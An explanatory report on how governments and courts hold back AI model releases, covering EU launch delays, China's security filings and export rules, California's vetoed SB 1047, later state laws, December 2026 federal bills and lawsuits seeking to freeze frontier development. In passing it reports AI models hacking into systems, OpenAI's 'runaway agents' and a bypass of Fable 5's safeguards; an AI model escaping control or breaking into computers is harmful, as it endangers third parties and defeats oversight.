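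The AI Office may also have too few staff for a long dispute. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Launches that companies delayed themselves

Some products have reached Europe late even though no regulator ordered a delay. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had planned to launch Bard in the EU that week but had not yet supplied enough information about privacy. Bard launched there in July. Anthropic opened Claude's website to the American and British public in July 2023 and to the EU only in May 2024. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU in February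 2025, more than two months after its American launch.

Meta gave the clearest explanation for withholding models from the EU. In July 2024 it said the regulatory environment was too unpredictable for it to release its next models that handle both images and text there. The licence for these open-weight models later denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. Apple postponed several AI features in the EU that summer and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

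Companies have reasons to exaggerate how much regulation delays their launches. Apple and Meta were both in dispute with the Commission at the time, and disappointed European customers were useful to them. Translation, staffing or a shortage of chips may also delay a launch. But the Irish regulator's statement about Bard shows that a company will sometimes wait for an official who has not issued an order, much as OpenAI later did with GPT-5.6.

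Claude was unavailable in the EU for ten months, about ten times as long as ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy. Uncertainty about the rules may therefore keep more products out of a market than formal blocks do. It keeps out harmless products as well as dangerous ones, because a cautious legal department will hold back any product it cannot classify. In each of these cases, the company launched elsewhere first.

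### China's checks before launch

Since August 2023, China has required any company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so in practice it works as a licence. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August.

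A technical standard from 2024, since replaced by a national one, explains what the assessment involved. The company had to:

- check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable;
- keep a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords;
- put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, with acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent;
- show that the model refused at least 95 per cent of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it was supposed to answer.

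A model could therefore pass while giving 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions. The standard listed 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and mentioned malware and biological weapons only briefly. A model that was very capable at hacking might pass easily if it didn't discuss politics.

The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 accepted that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. It doesn't publish how many it has rejected, and companies might not submit models they expect it to reject. The quick growth suggests that the process mostly changes services and doesn't often keep them off the market permanently.

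The filing requirement applies only to services for the public in mainland China, not to a company's internal use of a model or a service sold only abroad. It is most effective at keeping out foreign developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, and the country's internet filters also block ChatGPT, though some people reach it through VPNs.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls that would reach further. The draft puts 23 AI technologies under export control, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, and covers deploying restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

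Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence from Beijing to install a restricted model in a Riyadh data centre for a Saudi bank. It would not need one if the bank's staff used the same model on servers in China through a website or programming interface, because the draft exempts that kind of access. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5, by contrast, treated remote use as an export. The Chinese draft's reading of the word "export" is easier to defend, but it does not cover the most common way of using a model.

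The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so it would not cover R1 or Kimi K3. It could matter more for unreleased models. If officials decided that a Chinese developer's next model was too capable to share, they could keep its weights inside the country, which no European or American regulator could do. Beijing would be acting as the developer's home government, as Washington did in June 2026, and a developer cannot escape its home government by leaving one foreign market.

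## California's vetoed safety bill and the laws and lawsuits that followed

The officials who blocked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok had to rely on laws written for other purposes. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill specifically about frontier models. It would have made some releases illegal and let the state's attorney general ask a court to stop them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that don't ban risky releases, and by December 2026 members of Congress were proposing to let the federal government block such releases.

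### What SB 1047 would have banned

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations by a chip) and cost more than $100 million at market prices. It would also have covered any model made by giving a covered model substantial further training that cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds each year, but the dollar thresholds could have risen only with inflation.

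A model had to pass both thresholds to be covered, so cheaper computing would have narrowed the bill's reach. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million one year and the price then halved, a model trained with that many operations would cost $50 million and would not be covered. A developer could then have used up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the bill applied.

The central clause barred a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included deaths or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

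The ban would also have covered internal deployment. A developer could have used a model that posed such a risk only for training, testing or complying with the law. Google's use of Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite its own software, for example, would have had to meet the same standard as a public launch.

The bill exempted harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, but a developer could not have claimed this exemption just because a rival's covered frontier model gave the same answers. Google's safety framework, by contrast, lets the company take a rival's weaker safeguards into account.

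The bill would not have required anyone to approve a release in advance. The developer would have tested its own model, kept records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and sent the attorney general a signed statement within 30 days after the first release or use. The attorney general could then have sued for an injunction before any harm occurred. The formal power to block a release would have belonged to a judge, who would often have heard about the model only after people were using it. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations but had no say over individual models.

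Before training began, a developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. Companies that rented out large computing clusters also needed a way to shut down a customer's models. The shutdown rule did not cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, because the developer did not control them.

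For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill set a maximum fine of 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

### The votes and the veto

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and the Senate approved the final text the next day.

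*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that OpenAI was among the bill's many Silicon Valley opponents. Google and Meta also objected. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, had urged a veto and said afterwards that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments and got some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

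Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost instead of their actual risks, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on more evidence.

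His point about small models gained some support in 2026, when Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 was able to write the same exploit demonstration that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. But the models that alarmed officials enough to restrict them that year, such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, were among the most capable in the world and almost certainly large enough for SB 1047 to cover. Considering where a model is used makes sense for a hospital or a bank, but it is less useful against an attacker, who chooses where to use the model after its release.

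Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that Newsom had criticised it both for not going far enough and for going too far, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but this required 54 votes in the Assembly, 13 more than the bill had received by Engadget's count.

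### What the later state laws left out

Newsom set up a panel of experts, and a year to the day after the veto he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect some whistleblowers. It does not prohibit a release on the ground that the model is too dangerous. Legislators had weakened the bill further before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and raised the revenue at which the strictest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million.

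SB 53 does limit releases in one indirect way. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though only the attorney general can bring the case. Releasing a model that the framework commits the company to hold back is therefore illegal. But the fine is small for a company of this size, and the developer writes the framework. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore reduce its liability by promising less, and the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026.

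New York came closer to a ban on risky deployment. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

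Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). If an auditor finds that a company ignored its own rules, its managers may be more careful next time. But an annual audit is a poor way to stop a particular release, because a developer may launch several models between audits.

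All three states can therefore demand information and punish a company for withholding it, but none has kept the clause that would have made a dangerous release itself illegal. The proposed state power to block a release passed both houses of California's legislature but was gone within two years, even though models became much more capable over that period.

### The federal bills of December 2026

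Proposals in Congress have revived the idea of letting the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, each of which would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None of the three would override stricter state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | An advanced model would need approval before release |
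| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

Only MONITOR would require permission before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does through its informal review. If an official is slow or undecided, the model stays unreleased under MONITOR, whereas under a power to block, the launch goes ahead.

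The SAFE AI Act covers earlier stages of a company's work. Evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the act became law, but most of it would take 18 months to come into force. If the president signed it in June 2027, the main system would start in December 2028.

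A developer that lost before the new regulator could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside an agency's final decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. That would be more recourse than developers had in June 2026, because the export control law behind the order against Fable 5 exempts Commerce's decisions from most review of that kind. A lawsuit could still outlast the model's commercial life, so an appeal would help only if judges or the statute set short deadlines.

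There is also a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) lists kill switches among the subjects of bills waiting in committee. A kill switch stops a model that is already running, so it could deal with a danger that testers had missed, but by then customers would depend on the model and someone might have copied it.

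Bills not enacted by early January 2027 lapse with the current Congress, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. By November he had "expressed openness to more guardrails", according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

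Republican votes will probably decide the matter. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. The first version of the FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill leaves stricter state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. An obvious bargain would give Republicans a single national standard in return for a federal power to block deployment. Democrats' support may depend on how strong that power was, since states would be giving up laws they had already enacted.

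Public opinion favours some kind of law. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 AI bills approved by committees in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Asking a court to act without a new law

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the company's best on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No legislature had imposed such a limit. The groups also want an order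 stopping the companies from letting AI systems run or direct research into more capable ones.

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems help to build better ones, known as recursive self-improvement;
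- trying to build AGI, or AI well beyond human ability (superintelligence);
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers could lose control of.

They also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, a legal wrong that covers harm to public health and interference with property.

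Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the companies themselves. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also cites the hacking incidents of 2026, including access to an Australian government healthcare database.

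The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. Swenson reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this argument. In that case, the state's supreme court accepted such spending as a loss if it served the organisation's existing mission and was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

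The companies could also argue that in SB 53, legislators considered catastrophic risk and chose to require reports rather than impose bans. This matters because California's courts may not use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. The groups could reasonably answer that requiring a company to report a danger does not permit it to create one. Newsom's veto does not settle the question either, because the legislature had voted for the ban.

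The suit's greatest difficulty is probably the breadth of the remedy it seeks. California judges can decline such a case if it would require them to set complex policy that belongs to legislators or a specialist agency. Deciding how capable five companies may make their AI looks like that kind of policy. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes the evidence of control problems as increasingly persuasive but the case for this injunction as "considerably more difficult". The hacking incidents more directly support a narrower order, such as one requiring developers to isolate models from the internet during tests.

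A judge would also have to define "more capable". On one reading, the order would forbid a new model that was better at diagnosing disease but no better at hacking, though such a model might add little to the danger. The baseline is unclear too. If a company's most capable system on 12 November was unreleased, the order might still let the company release it.

By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. An injunction would bind only the companies in the case, so developers in China and elsewhere could continue.

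State attorneys general have made similar requests, and they generally do not have to show that they lost money. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and other users. On 28 September, it asked a judge in Highlands County to stop the company from developing new models without independent guardrails. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states that sued in October want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

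After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, because the company was already under pressure over its runaway agents. No court has yet ordered a developer to hold back a frontier model on safety grounds.

Slowing down voluntarily also has legal risks. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that their public agreement to "pace the frontier" illegally restrains competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division are also defendants in a separate case for developing AI too fast.

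### Should a statute create a veto?

If a statute makes every developer wait, the companies do not need the kind of agreement among themselves that led to the antitrust suit, and a careful developer does not lose customers to a less careful rival. A statute can also address the main weakness of relying on managers, staff and hosts, which is that each can refuse only their own part in a deployment. It could also require reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal, none of which OpenAI had when officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

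Opponents can answer that regulators will make many mistakes, because most models are probably not catastrophically dangerous. Suppose officials review 40 models a year and one is too dangerous to release. If their tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 per cent of safe ones, they would block, on average, 0.9 dangerous models and 3.9 safe ones a year. About four in five refusals would be wrong. That could still be worthwhile if each wrong refusal meant only a two-week delay while testers rechecked the model, and the one right refusal prevented a disaster. It would be much harder to defend if refusals lasted for years.

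Better tests would reduce the errors, but the government would need people able to run them. Its testers examined Fable 5 before the launch and apparently missed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found within two days. The SAFE AI Act tries to solve this by putting evaluators inside the companies, where they would learn more but might come to share the companies' outlook. Independent organisations, which MONITOR and FRONTIER would use, could hire specialists more easily. But if developers choose and pay these organisations, they will have a reason to test less strictly.

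Letting an official halt a release alone is faster than requiring a court order, but easier to abuse. A commerce secretary can sign a halting order in an afternoon, as Howard Lutnick showed, but serves at the president's pleasure and may favour some companies over others. SB 1047 would have required an elected attorney general to persuade a judge, which is slower. A statute could instead let an official stop a release for, say, 14 days and require a court's approval for anything longer. The official could then act on an urgent warning but would soon have to produce evidence. The proposals' emergency orders, outside testing and court review could fit into such an arrangement, though none of the bills depends on a judge's agreement as SB 1047 did.

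A ban on risky releases would hurt developers of open-weight models most. SB 1047 counted harm from modified copies of a model, including copies with the safeguards removed. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for tampering and cut off the user, but a company that publishes the weights would have had to judge in advance what others might do with them. For a sufficiently capable model, the only lawful option might have been not to publish.

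Supporters of the ban would say this is the right result, since an irreversible release deserves a higher standard. The ban would burden researchers and small companies that rely on free models, and no American judge or official could stop China's Moonshot from supplying them instead. The ban's benefit therefore depends on how far American open models are ahead of foreign ones. If the lead is only a few months, the ban would mostly just delay the open release of equally capable models by that long.
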